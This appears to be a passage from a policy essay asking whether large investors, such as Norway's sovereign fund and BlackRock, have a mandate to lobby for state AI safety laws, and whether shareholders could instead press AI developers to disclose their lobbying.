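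In the United States, it is unclear whether any large pension fund or asset manager took a public position on SB 53 or on New York's RAISE Act, which also requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal* describes a letter from state legislators opposing a draft federal law that would override state AI laws for three years. A universal owner that wanted binding rules would have an obvious interest in that dispute, but there is no clear sign that large investors have sent a similar letter.

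### Do investors have a mandate to shape the law?

Savers hire a fund to invest their money, and many would object if it used their savings to campaign for laws they oppose. The objection is stronger for a sovereign fund, because lobbying by Norway's fund in California could look like interference by a foreign state. In *The Finance Speech*, Tangen (2026) takes a narrow view of the fund manager's role within Norway. Tangen declined to say whether the country spends too much of the fund, saying "My job is simply to earn as much money as possible". Tangen acknowledges that nuclear war or biological terrorism would make the fund worthless, then turns to more likely dangers and discusses AI mainly as a bubble that might burst.

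The fund's rules leave some room for a broader role. Norges Bank (2015) sets the objective as the highest possible return, but says this return depends on sustainable development and legitimate, well-functioning markets. A fund that supports an AI safety law because a catastrophe would destroy its investments is arguably still pursuing that objective. The argument is weaker for a law whose benefits fall mostly outside the portfolio.

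Lobbying can also be defended as more democratic than stewardship. If BlackRock persuaded every developer to delay its models, a private company would have set national policy in meetings that nobody else could attend. When it publicly supports a bill instead, legislators can hear its critics and vote the bill down. However, rich investors have more access to legislators than the public does, and they might use it to obtain rules that protect large companies but leave households exposed.

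Shareholders can avoid part of this problem by asking developers to disclose their own lobbying. Climate Action 100+ asked this of the consumer goods company Unilever, which in 2024 published a review of the climate positions of 27 trade associations it belonged to. Within about a year, the number whose positions did not conflict with Unilever's climate goals had risen from 13 to 18. Unilever had little to lose from climate laws, so an AI developer would probably resist more. But asking Microsoft or Amazon to publish what they and their trade associations tell legislators about AI safety bills would take few resources, and shareholders would not need to agree on how dangerous AI is.
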